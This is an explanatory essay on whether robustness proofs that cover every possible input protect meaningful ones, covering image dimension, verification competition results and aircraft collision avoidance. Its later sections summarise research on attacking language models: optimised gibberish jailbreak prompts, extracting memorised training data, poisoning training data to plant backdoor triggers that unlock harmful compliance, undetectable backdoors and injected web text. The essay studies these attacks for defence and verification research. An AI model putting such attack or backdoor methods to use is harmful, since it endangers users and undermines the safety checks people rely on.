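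If a reader can still follow a 1,000-token text after someone replaces any 50 of its tokens with arbitrary ones, each text has at most about 2^1,063 readable variants. Counting these variants raises the estimated share of meaningful inputs from 2^−14,500 to at most 2^−13,437. Although the estimate is based on one company's code, a competent person would also accept recipes, chat messages and essays as meaningful prompts. Such text may be harder to predict, but even at 5 bits per token the share of undamaged texts would be only about 2^−10,600.

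### The dimension of image data

Intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed to describe the data, is another way to describe how thin the meaningful set is. A curled wire has intrinsic dimension 1 although it sits in a three-dimensional room. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) defines this precisely using the probability that a data point falls within a distance r of a given point. If that probability is proportional to r^d for small r, the local dimension at that point is d. Doubling r captures twice as many points on a wire and four times as many on a flat sheet.

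Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated d from the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours in the dataset. For ImageNet images, which have 150,528 values each, the estimates were between 26 and 43, depending on the number of neighbours. They checked the method on artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates settled near ten. Other methods give a wider range. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), the estimates for photographs of koalas run from 21 to 45, and reach about 72 after an adjustment for contrast.

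These numbers seem to contradict the entropy estimate. Forty-three variables at a generous 100 bits each would describe a photograph in 4,300 bits, but the density model needs nearly 400,000. The gap is probably due to scale. Even neighbouring photographs in a dataset differ in large ways, such as pose and lighting, so the distances between them are a poor measure of pixel-level texture and sensor noise, which b includes. Guth and colleagues measured dimension at several scales in 4,096-dimensional images. Simple pictures had low-dimensional surroundings even at fairly small scales, while densely textured ones had nearly full-dimensional surroundings even at fairly large scales. The common description of photographs as lying on a single low-dimensional surface is therefore too simple, particularly for busy scenes.

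Where the sheet is a good description, nearly every direction leads off it. If a flat sheet has d dimensions and the space around it has D, a random step from a point on the sheet has, on average, d/D of its squared length along the sheet. With d = 43 and D = 150,528, that is 0.03%. A short random step adds faint grain to the photograph, and a long enough one turns it into static.

Most static, however, is far from any photograph. Salvatore and colleagues calculated how far a random image is from a d-dimensional ellipsoid (a stretched ball) placed at random in the domain. The expected squared distance is about

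(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. When d is small, this is close to D/6, the expected squared distance between two random images. If photographs of one class formed such an ellipsoid, a random image would be about as far from the nearest of them as from another random image.

Networks can assign a class to a much wider range of images than real photographs of that class. Salvatore and colleagues started from random static and adjusted it until a classifier assigned it to a chosen class with over 90% confidence. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the resulting images varied along more than 130,000 dimensions, while real photographs of one class varied along about 20. They ran a similar search on CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption. Photographs typically score about 0.3 against a simple caption, but the search found images that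 looked like noise and scored above 0.6.

They conclude that a network's confident region for each class fills so much of the domain that every photograph is close to the regions of wrong classes, which would explain adversarial examples. The more robust of the 18 networks they tested had lower-dimensional confident regions, which fits this explanation. But the search starts from static and stops as soon as it reaches the threshold, so its results keep much of the variety of static. A set can also extend in every dimension while filling a negligible share of the volume. The experiment shows that confident regions contain very diverse noise, but it is weaker evidence about how much of the domain they fill.

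### Shares, averages and universal claims

Uniform sampling will never find a photograph in practice. A machine that drew a billion billion random images per second for 14 billion years would make about 4 × 10³⁵ draws. The chance that any of them would be within eight levels of an image at least as probable as the average photograph is below 10^−57,000. For 1,000-token texts, the chance is below 10^−2,800, even assuming 5 bits per token and allowing 50 damaged tokens.

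A guarantee about uniformly random inputs is therefore a guarantee about noise. If a classifier passes a robustness test on a million uniformly drawn images, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than three in a million such images. It could still fail on every photograph ever taken. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reject the uniform distribution in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* because it does not correspond to meaningful inputs.

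Proofs that cover nearly all of the domain have the same weakness. Suppose a verifier divides the domain into boxes and proves a property on boxes that make up 99.9999% of the volume. All the photographs could lie in the remaining 0.0001%, so the high percentage doesn't guarantee that the property holds for any of them.

A proof that covers every input does not weight inputs by how common they are. If a property holds throughout the domain, it holds on each photograph, however small a share of the domain photographs occupy. Ordinary software verification routinely relies on this. A proof that a program correctly sorts every list of 1,000 integers applies almost entirely to random lists that nobody will ever need to sort, but it also covers a list of invoice numbers that someone does need to sort.

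The argument that whole-domain guarantees are meaningless because meaningful inputs are a tiny share of the domain would, if it worked, also discredit local robustness. About 2^615,278 images have every pixel value within eight levels of a given photograph, and at most one in 2^217,884 of them is as probable as the average photograph. No camera would produce almost any of the images that a local proof covers, but the proof is useful because an attacker can produce them. Critics of whole-domain guarantees can reply that these altered photographs are still recognisable, whereas static is not. That reply is about which inputs matter rather than how large a share they make up, so it would apply equally if static made up only half of the domain.

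## Whether a proof over all inputs protects the meaningful ones

Defenders of whole-domain guarantees argue in three steps:

1. Whatever holds for every input in the domain holds for every meaningful input.
2. Nobody can describe the meaningful inputs formally, so a verifier cannot check those alone.
3. A verifier should therefore check the whole domain, which is sure to contain them.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their definition covers "meaningless noise" as well as real images. They defend it on the grounds that restricting it to real images would require a formal description of them, which they call "generally nonexistent". They therefore suggest viewing the definition as "over-approximating the space of meaningful inputs" on which the network is confident enough.

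Engineers often use over-approximation to verify programs. To prove that a property Q holds on a set M that is hard to describe, they prove it on a set X that contains M and is easy to describe. If Q holds throughout X, it also holds throughout M, so the objections concern whether Q can be proved on X and whether Q is the right property to prove. If the proof fails, Q may still hold throughout M, because the counterexample may lie outside M.

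The second step is open to doubt. Li and colleagues propose describing meaningful inputs with probabilistic programs, which generate new examples of a class by making a series of random choices. Other researchers verify a network on everything that an image generator can draw within stated ranges. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) includes tasks whose generator draws the view from a car using five numbers: the distance to the vehicle ahead and four that control the surroundings. VeriFlow, another verification method, searches only inputs that are likely under a density model. All these descriptions may leave out some real images. Because which inputs count as meaningful depends on human judgement, nobody can prove that a narrower description includes them all, so a weaker form of the second step still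 holds.

### When a proof fails only on noise

Suppose a network is stable on every photograph but unstable on one pattern of stripes. A verifier that covers every possible input will correctly report the stripes as a counterexample, but the designer won't learn from this whether the network is stable on photographs.

If the guarantee applies only above a confidence threshold, such failures weaken it but don't invalidate it. Let δ_X be the smallest lead at which the network is robust on the whole domain X, and δ_M the smallest at which it is robust on the meaningful inputs M. Since M is part of X, δ_M is at most δ_X. A photograph whose lead falls between the two is safe from the perturbation, but the whole-domain guarantee does not cover it.

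VHAGaR found counterexamples at much higher leads than a search of dataset images did, which suggests that the gap could be wide. But the dataset may lack the real images on which the networks fail.

Inspecting counterexamples would not settle the matter either. A verifier typically returns one counterexample at a time. If the designer dismisses it as noise and excludes a small neighbourhood around it, the next search can return more noise, and there are far too many noisy images to exclude this way.

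One of the competition's text tasks has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It uses two small classifiers, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and one for medical queries. Software converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, called an embedding. For each sentence, the task's designers generated variants with the same meaning and computed the smallest box containing all their embeddings. A verifier must prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

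Verifiers found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes. Each counterexample is a list of 30 numbers that may not be the embedding of any sentence. The 61% failure rate therefore does not measure how many sentences have a rewording that fools the classifier. The 418 successful proofs are easier to interpret, since each covers every variant that the designers generated for one sentence.

A counterexample made of noise can still matter if an attacker can feed it to the network and gain from the result. It is then evidence about attacks that use noise, but the designer doesn't know from it whether the network is stable on photographs.

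### Where a small change should alter the answer

Some meaningful images lie close to a true boundary between classes. If the top of a handwritten 4 is almost closed, a little more ink turns it into a 9. A robustness proof that covers a change across such a boundary guarantees a mistake, because the model must give the same answer before and after the change. Researchers call an input an invariance-based adversarial example when a change alters its true class but not the model's answer.

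Li and colleagues separate two requirements: a classifier's answer should stay the same after its input is changed, and its answer should match the true class of the changed input. A perfect classifier always meets the second but fails the first near the boundaries between true classes. Checking the second requires knowing the true class of every changed input, but that class is unknown for most images, and static has none. Robustness definitions therefore usually rely on the first.

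Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, measured how often true boundaries cause false positives in local checks. They count a counterexample as a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new answer for the altered image. In one case, an altered 0 looked like a 6, so the network's answer of 6 was reasonable. They ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier, on three digit classifiers and three classifiers of small colour photographs.

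There were too many counterexamples for people to examine, so Afzal and colleagues used panels of other networks in place of the expert. They used nine networks for digits and 13 for photographs, and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. Across all the networks tested, 190 of 3,320 digit counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 photograph counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives. The rates they highlight, 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, match only the first network of each kind.

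They then checked the panel's decisions for those two networks by eye and corrected them. After the corrections, 79 of 695 digit counterexamples (11.4%, though they report 12.86%) and 35 of 615 photograph counterexamples (5.7%) were false positives. The rest were genuine errors, so true boundaries are a real but minor problem for local checks at these sizes of change.

The study provides little evidence about noise, because every counterexample was too close to a real image to be pure static. Each channel value differed from the real image's by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A search over the whole domain does not require counterexamples to be close to a real image.

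Afzal and colleagues also tried a remedy that let the network give any answer the panel accepted for the original image, so its answer for an ambiguous 4 could change to 9 but not to 8. The number of successful proofs for digits rose from 1,572 to 1,682, and the false-positive rate for the hand-checked digit network fell to 3.2%. Extending this remedy to the whole domain would be difficult because the verifier would also have to analyse the panel's nine networks, and it would treat their labels for static as correct.

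Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen offer a simpler relaxation that does work on the whole domain. A designer can forbid only certain confusions, for example by allowing alterations to change an image's label from dog to cat but not from dog to truck. The guarantee then no longer requires mistakes between classes that blend into each other, but it also permits real mistakes between them, since altering a clear image of a dog may change its label to cat too.

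Confidence thresholds help only if the network is unsure near the true boundaries between classes. If it is highly confident that an image shows a 4 just before the gap at the top closes, the one-sided definition requires it to label the resulting 9 as a 4 too.

### Does stability on noise cost accuracy?

A network has limited capacity, so making it stable on static might reduce its accuracy on photographs. In principle, however, stability on noise need not cost anything. Let Aᵢ be the set of all meaningful images of class i, and dist(x, Aᵢ) the distance from x to the nearest of them, measured by the largest change to any channel value. Consider a classifier that gives class i the score

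fᵢ(x) = −dist(x, Aᵢ).

Suppose a classifier scores each class by the negative of the distance from the input to the nearest meaningful image of that class. Changing any input, whether a photograph or static, by at most ε then changes each score by at most ε, so the answer cannot change if the top score leads by more than 2ε. If meaningful images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, each one scores 0 for its own class and less than −2ε for every other class. The classifier therefore labels every meaningful image correctly, and its guarantee over all inputs ensures that no change of at most ε alters those labels.

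Nobody can build this classifier, because it requires the missing description of the meaningful images. The assumption about distances also fails for ambiguous 4s and 9s. But the example shows that any loss of accuracy must come from ambiguous images or from the limits of real networks and training methods. Requiring stability on noise does not by itself reduce accuracy.

The competition report contains figures on a related trade-off. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers so that their local robustness would be easier to prove. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images a network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier also proves local robustness. The results below are for one architecture and one set of small photographs.

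| ε used in training and proof | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |

Requiring stability over changes four times as large lowered standard accuracy by 26 percentage points. This training targets stability near real images, so accuracy falls substantially even before stability on noise is required. Measuring how much further it would fall with that requirement would mean comparing networks trained for stability everywhere with similar networks trained for stability only near real images.

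Slow proofs also make the trade-off look worse than it is. At ε = 2/255, a wider network had higher standard accuracy (85.37%) but lower certified accuracy (60.28%) than a narrower one. The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the test images for the wider network and 6.58% for the narrower one. If both networks were robust on every unresolved image, the wider one would have the higher certified accuracy, at 74.61% compared with 72.62%.

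### A critique of local and global guarantees

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more sweeping objection in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*. They prove the familiar result that only a constant classifier can satisfy the naive definition of global robustness. Every other classifier with continuous inputs therefore has an input at which it is not locally robust for any ε above zero. They conclude that nobody can certify such a classifier if certification means guaranteeing a constant answer around every input.

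They illustrate this with a classifier trained on five numbers: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 belong to one class, and 0.7 and 1 to the other. The trained classifier changes its answer at about 0.6946. Someone who checks only the training data would call it robust for any ε below 0.0054, but at 0.6946 it isn't robust for any ε, however small.

In the version published in 2025, Izza and Marques-Silva also report searches on five image-processing networks. On three of the networks, they found a pair of nearby inputs with different answers at every ε they tried, down to 0.001, and each search took less than a minute. The searches on the other two reached the one-hour limit. Izza and Marques-Silva called efforts to certify robustness "necessarily futile" in the 2023 version, but softened this to "can be ineffective" in 2025.

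The proof is correct, but it refutes only the naive definition. Definitions that let the model abstain or that set a confidence threshold exempt the inputs where failure is unavoidable. The theorem also does not show that those inputs are meaningful. For a digit classifier, they could be blends that do not look like any digit, or ambiguous digits for which either answer is acceptable.

Izza and Marques-Silva also argue that any competition result showing a network to be robust must be wrong. They misread the results, since a local proof remains true even if the network fails elsewhere.

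They anticipate the objection that only likely inputs matter, and give three answers. Any estimate of the distribution is based on a negligible fraction of the domain, a low probability does not make an input impossible, and they see no clear way for verifiers based on automated reasoning to take a distribution into account. VeriFlow's use of a density model weakens the third answer, but the first two are sound. They also mention using explicit rules to exclude impossible inputs, such as those with contradictory facts about a person's age, but leave this to future work.

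Together with a repaired definition, these answers support the over-approximation argument. They show why proving robustness only locally or only for likely inputs leaves gaps that a proof over the whole domain would close.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

α,β-CROWN, the winner of the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, settled 3,164 of its 3,373 tasks (94%) with a proof or a counterexample. You can't reliably tell what such a proof covers from the size of the network.

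| Networks | Input values | Parameters | What one proof covers | Settled by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 2 to 6 | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within the bounds | 12 of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | A region of possible encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 2 | 17,000 to 67 million | Every input between −2 and 2 | 32 of 32 |
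| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to one image | 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | Changes to one photograph | 18 of 18 |

In these examples, only networks with at most six input values have proofs that cover a whole range of inputs. The lattice networks can be very large, but most of their weights are zero. For networks with thousands of input values, each proof concerns a single image. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer tasks. Those results cannot show whether its proofs are sound, because the task designers had removed most images with counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere.

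Global robustness requires comparing two runs of the same network. Until 2026, the competition's standard language for writing properties could not express this comparison. The new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can, so future competitions could include global robustness tasks.

AI has already made verifiers easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write Vibecheck over two months. Vibecheck came second and settled 3,108 tasks with no incorrect results, while the winner had one.

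AI could also write the proofs themselves in a proof assistant, a program such as Lean that checks every step of an argument. But Daggitt (2026) warns that just writing down a network may crash a proof assistant, since even small networks can have tens of millions of parameters. It may be more practical for specialised verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check. The competition's organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

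Reducing the computation a proof needs would not answer the objections about noise and true boundaries. A faster verifier would find the striped pattern sooner, but we still could not use it to draw conclusions about photographs. A property that requires the same answer for a 4 and a 9 would also still be wrong.

Faster verifiers would help more with accuracy. They would finish checking the images on which they now run out of time, and designers could run them repeatedly during training and correct the failures they find. Faster verifiers would also make it practical to check many narrower sets of inputs.

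### Where the argument works: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural network version consists of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to another aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five options for advice, such as "clear of conflict" or a left turn, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

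Almost every combination of these numbers within their bounds describes an encounter that could happen, so a proof over the whole domain covers very few meaningless inputs. Engineers can simulate the encounter in a counterexample and judge it, whereas a counterexample from an image domain may be visual noise.

The ten standard properties from the Reluplex paper also avoid the problem of true boundaries. They specify what the advice should be in given situations, without requiring it to stay the same everywhere. For example, one property forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Engineers can choose situations in which the right advice is not in doubt. Naive global robustness would be wrong even for ACAS Xu, because at some point a slight change in the other aircraft's position should switch the advice from a left turn to a right turn.

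The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 tasks. In the original work, verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some tasks did not finish. In 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per task, three verifiers settled all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Faster proofs were directly useful here because the other objections hardly apply.

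These guarantees are still domain-relative, since each property covers only some of the possible encounters. They also concern one piece of advice at a time, so a network could satisfy every property and still give a sequence of advice that leads to a collision. Sasaki et al. (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, distinguish such checks of a network on its own from checks of how a whole system behaves over time.

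The safety certificates in the table address both limits for simpler systems. A certificate is a network that marks some states of a machine as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety rules, and that the controller never takes the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. The proof covers every state within the bounds. The network being checked includes the controller and the machine's equations of motion, so a proof applies to the real machine only as far as those equations describe how it moves. Six of the 12 networks passed, and the other six had counterexamples.

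## Whether meaningless inputs can cause harm

A counterexample made of noise matters only if the noise can reach the deployed model and the resulting failure would hurt someone. Both depend on who or what chooses the input. Any particular meaningless input rarely occurs by chance, but an attacker can search for one that causes a harmful failure and send it repeatedly.

### Ordinary users

People sometimes send nonsense to chatbots by accident, for example by pasting the wrong file. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case in *Retracing the Past*. They gave each model 500 prompts of 20 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, then checked whether the response repeated at least 50 consecutive tokens from public training datasets. The version of Llama 2 70B that only continues text did so in 10.8% of tries. For three models trained further as assistants, the rate was between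 0% and 1.2%.

The leaks may not have depended on the input being nonsense, since five-token fragments of Wikipedia also drew training text out of the same Llama 2 model in 8.6% of tries. Much of the text that models repeated was formulaic, such as factual summaries and software metadata, so a user who triggered a leak by accident would usually see something harmless.

Accidental inputs are even less likely to trigger a specific harmful response. In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used an automated search to find gibberish prompts that made chat models output a chosen sentence. When they removed a single token from prompts that worked, the success rate fell below 20%, which suggests that such prompts are hard to produce by chance.

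### Faulty sensors and corrupted files

Meaningless inputs can arise by accident, as when a damaged camera sends black frames, static or stripes. If a known fault produces stripes, a striped counterexample could really occur. But a given fault produces a narrow range of patterns, so engineers can test many of them directly.

Robustness is also the wrong property to prove here, since a classifier can be perfectly robust on static and still label all of it "clear road". The car needs a model that abstains on such frames, or other software that detects the fault and stops relying on the camera.

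Corrupted text can cause errors that are harder to notice. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested models on harmful requests that were encoded or had altered spelling. Models often wrote that they had decoded the text, then answered an unrelated question. Mistral 7B responded to a request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. When some letters were replaced with lookalikes from other alphabets, Llama 3.1 8B produced Cyrillic text for 23 of 300 prompts.

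Misreading a harmful request does little damage, but misreading a corrupted medical record could be dangerous, because a reader can't tell from a fluent answer that the model made a mistake.

### Attackers who search for strange prompts

Cherepanova and Zou searched for meaningless prompts that would make language models produce 800 target sentences, taken from Wikipedia, news headlines, company emails and a collection of toxic text. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the search succeeded on 55% of the toxic sentences and 40% of the Wikipedia sentences. Safety training should have made the toxic sentences harder to produce, so the researchers suggest that it may not extend to such unusual prompts. The sentences also differed in length and predictability, which affected success and could explain part of the gap.

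Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, searched for 100-token prompts that contained no readable request but led to harmful answers. They tried 50 harmful targets on each of four models with roughly 7 billion parameters. The search succeeded for 52% of targets on Gemma, 62% on Llama 2, 64% on Qwen 2.5 and 90% on Mistral. A target counted as a success if another model judged any response during the search to be fully harmful and on topic, a standard that favors the attacker. Successful searches averaged 18,000 to 49,000 evaluations, depending on the model. An attacker can automate that many attempts, but an ordinary user would not make them by accident.

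Strange prompts have also exposed private data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) describes an attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a pointless repetitive task until it began producing unrelated text instead. It then repeated training data 150 times as often as in normal use. With $200 of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained some that the model had memorised.

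Tests with natural prompts would have given little warning. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 of the longest passages they had recovered and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% correctly, although it had already produced all of them in response to the strange prompts.

Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the flaw and waited 90 days before publishing. According to 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service*, ChatGPT then began flagging such requests as violations. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried. When Ko and colleagues later tested it on six open models, it drew out exact training text in at most 0.2% of tries. But blocking one kind of prompt does not remove memorised text from a model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues,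 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's safety training and recover thousands of passages.

### Text that people cannot read but models can

Language models can extract meaning from some text that looks like gibberish. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewrote short passages as jumbles of code fragments, punctuation and words from several languages. They used two small models to find these versions, then gave them to five other models and asked ordinary questions about the content. The passages described invented things, so the models could not answer from memory.

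On average, the five models kept 82.0% of their normal accuracy on these passages and 61.6% on simple math problems. GPT-4o answered 88% of the questions about the rewritten passages correctly, compared with 98% for the originals. Many of the strings still contained important words from the original text, and GPT-4o scored 61% when the researchers only shuffled the words and added stray symbols. Keywords therefore explain much of the result, but GPT-4o scored considerably higher on the strings produced by the search than on shuffled text.

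This complicates excluding meaningless inputs. A guarantee that covers only inputs people recognise as meaningful leaves out strings that a person would dismiss as noise but that a model could respond to as requests. A person checking prompts for harmful requests could miss these strings for the same reason.

### Triggers hidden in training data

An attacker who can add documents to the training data can create a weakness instead of searching for one afterwards. This weakness, called a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

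Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how many training documents it takes to make a language model output gibberish after a trigger string. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which random tokens followed the trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

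Producing gibberish is mainly a nuisance. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues further trained the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Similar-looking triggers usually had no effect, so a tester could try many strings, come close to the right one, and notice nothing.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that one type did survive in agents with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. On prompts without the trigger, the agents produced the attacker's chosen output in at most 0.06% of samples. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed the backdoor either, because average scores after the first stage stayed within one percentage point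 of the clean models'. But the poisoned text made up 0.1% of the training data, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models, so it is unclear whether 250 documents could create a backdoor that survives.

Defenders can recover a trigger rule of this kind if they have enough examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that depend only on how the attacker labels the poisoned examples. Training on those examples teaches the model to distinguish triggers from other inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and obtain a detector, so a secret key does not help the attacker. The theorem assumes the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part.

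### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A dishonest developer who controls the whole training process can hide a backdoor in a model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it guarantee approval of any application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

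One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone can check the signature with a public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The dishonest developer treats part of each input as a message and another part, where small changes are hard to notice, as a possible signature. A checking routine runs alongside the original classifier and overrides its answer only when the signature is valid.

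Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any classifier can be altered this way if one-way functions exist. Such functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can then find even one input on which the original and altered classifiers disagree. Someone who reads the altered classifier's code might notice the checking routine but still could not find an input that activates it.

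Another construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the network's weights and training data. It applies to certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights the developer normally draws at random. A dishonest developer instead draws weights with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the sign of every value in the hidden layer, which flips the answer. No efficient algorithm can distinguish this network from an honest developer's if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are as hard as cryptographers believe.

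Testing random inputs would almost certainly miss the signature backdoor. If a signature has 256 bits and each message has only one valid signature, a random input would activate the backdoor with probability 2^−256. Real loan applications would be no more likely to activate it, and the theorem also rules out finding an activating input through any efficient targeted search. The bank would see the same clean test results whether or not the backdoor existed.

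A sound verifier gives the bank better protection because it can never prove that the altered classifier is robust. It might run out of time or return "inconclusive", but the bank could reject any classifier that lacks a proof. This is a reason to prefer proofs to sampling, but not to require proofs that cover gibberish. An application with a few unusual digits in the loan amount is still readable, so a proof over all valid applications would be enough.

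Goldwasser and colleagues also call undetectable backdoors a "roadblock" to certifying robustness. If an efficient, sound verifier could prove robustness for a reasonable share of honestly trained networks, it would provide the efficient test for backdoors that the theorem rules out, because it could never prove robustness for a backdoored network. For the networks covered by the second construction, efficient verification must therefore fail on almost all honest networks too. Networks designed for easy certification, such as those of Leino and colleagues, can avoid this problem because they already have an efficient check, which would expose a backdoor that broke the certified robustness.

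Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, identify another limit of the second construction. In the construction's main version, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides. A search could therefore show that the network is not robust, but not that someone had planted a backdoor.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a backdoor for some deep networks whose first layer compresses the input with a fixed random matrix. Even someone with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the altered networks from unaltered ones. The key lets its holder change any input without much effect on the output, which nobody else can do efficiently. A robustness proof would not rule this out, because robustness limits how much the output can change but doesn't require it to change by any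 minimum amount. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends undetectable backdoors to already trained networks by editing their weights.

### Text from other programs and AI agents

Language models increasingly read text that no person typed, including search results, error messages and the output of other models. A corrupted log file can put nonsense into an agent's input even when no one is attacking it. An attacker who can't send prompts directly could put text on a web page that the agent will read.

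Models can also produce nonsense themselves, which checking only user input would not catch. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes short bursts of seemingly random tokens in the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, such as a Tibetan token in an otherwise coherent passage. The model mostly ignored these tokens. But when reasoning that contained gibberish led to a correct answer, training rewarded the gibberish too, which could make it more common.

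The harm from a failure depends on what the system can do. A chatbot produces bad text, while an agent with access to a computer may run a harmful command. If the agent has a backdoor, an attacker may only need to place the trigger in a file or web page that the agent opens.

### Fluent attacks and the inputs that count

Many harmful prompts are readable, so dealing with gibberish solves only part of the problem. Rando and Vaiter note that an earlier attack, which kept a readable request and added a short optimised string, succeeded on all the same targets with far fewer attempts. Backdoor triggers can also be fluent. Kaneko discusses triggers based on sentence structure or writing style, which contain no strange strings.

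Extracting memorised text may not require a strange prompt either. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers asked commercial models to continue a short phrase from the start of a book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied directly, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

A guarantee over every possible input would also cover these readable prompts, but a stable model can still be unsafe, for example if it gives the same dangerous answer to every version of a harmful request. The model may also be surjective, meaning that every possible output has some input that produces it. In that case, no guarantee could rule out a given output on all prompts.

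The inputs that matter are therefore those that can reach the model, and how much weight each deserves depends on who controls it. If an input arises by chance, its weight should reflect how often it occurs and how much harm it would cause. If an attacker chooses it, frequency matters much less than whether the attacker can find the input, deliver it and benefit from the failure.

Suppose one input in a trillion makes an image classifier fail, and a website sends it a billion images a day. If those images are a random sample of all inputs, the classifier will fail about once every 1,000 days. But an attacker who knows a harmful image can upload it every day, so its rarity is no reason to discount it, even if no tester could find it. The image can be ignored if the classifier only receives pictures from a secure camera that cannot produce it.

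## What a guarantee over every prompt would mean for a language model

A chatbot with a public text box can receive anything a person types or pastes, so a guarantee over every prompt would cover the inputs that attackers use. But it is hard to choose a property that should hold for every prompt. Robustness to small changes, the usual property for image classifiers, does not suit text.

### Why sameness of output does not suit text

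Robustness makes sense for images because changing every pixel slightly rarely changes what a picture shows. Text has no comparable slight change. "Which of these mushrooms are safe to eat?" and "Which of these mushrooms are not safe to eat?" differ by one word but need opposite answers. "Tell me what fungi here I could cook without falling ill" shares no words with the first question but should get the same answer.

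Requiring the model to give the same answer after one token is added would therefore force a mistake on the first pair, and the rule wouldn't cover the paraphrase. Allowing more changes doesn't help, because a limit high enough to include the paraphrase lets every word be different, so it also includes unrelated sentences of the same length. Researchers can measure distance between embeddings instead, but sentences with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings, and most points near a sentence's embedding don't correspond to any text.

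"The same output" is also hard to define. A classifier picks from a short list of answers, while a language model samples its words, so it may phrase its reply to the same prompt differently each time. Comparing two replies by meaning requires the same missing measure of distance between texts.

A stable model can still be unsafe, so it is more natural to restrict what the model may output for any prompt. In the notation ∀x, y. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y), P then holds for every prompt and Q restricts the output. This kind of property applies to one run of the model at a time, so a model can satisfy it without being a constant function. Its answers can differ from prompt to prompt as long as none of them is forbidden.

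### Making a text impossible

Suppose s is a text that a developer never wants the model to write, such as working instructions for making a nerve agent. The strictest property is that no prompt ever produces it:

for every prompt x: P(s | x) = 0.

Every standard language model fails this under plain sampling. Softmax gives token i the probability

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_V)),

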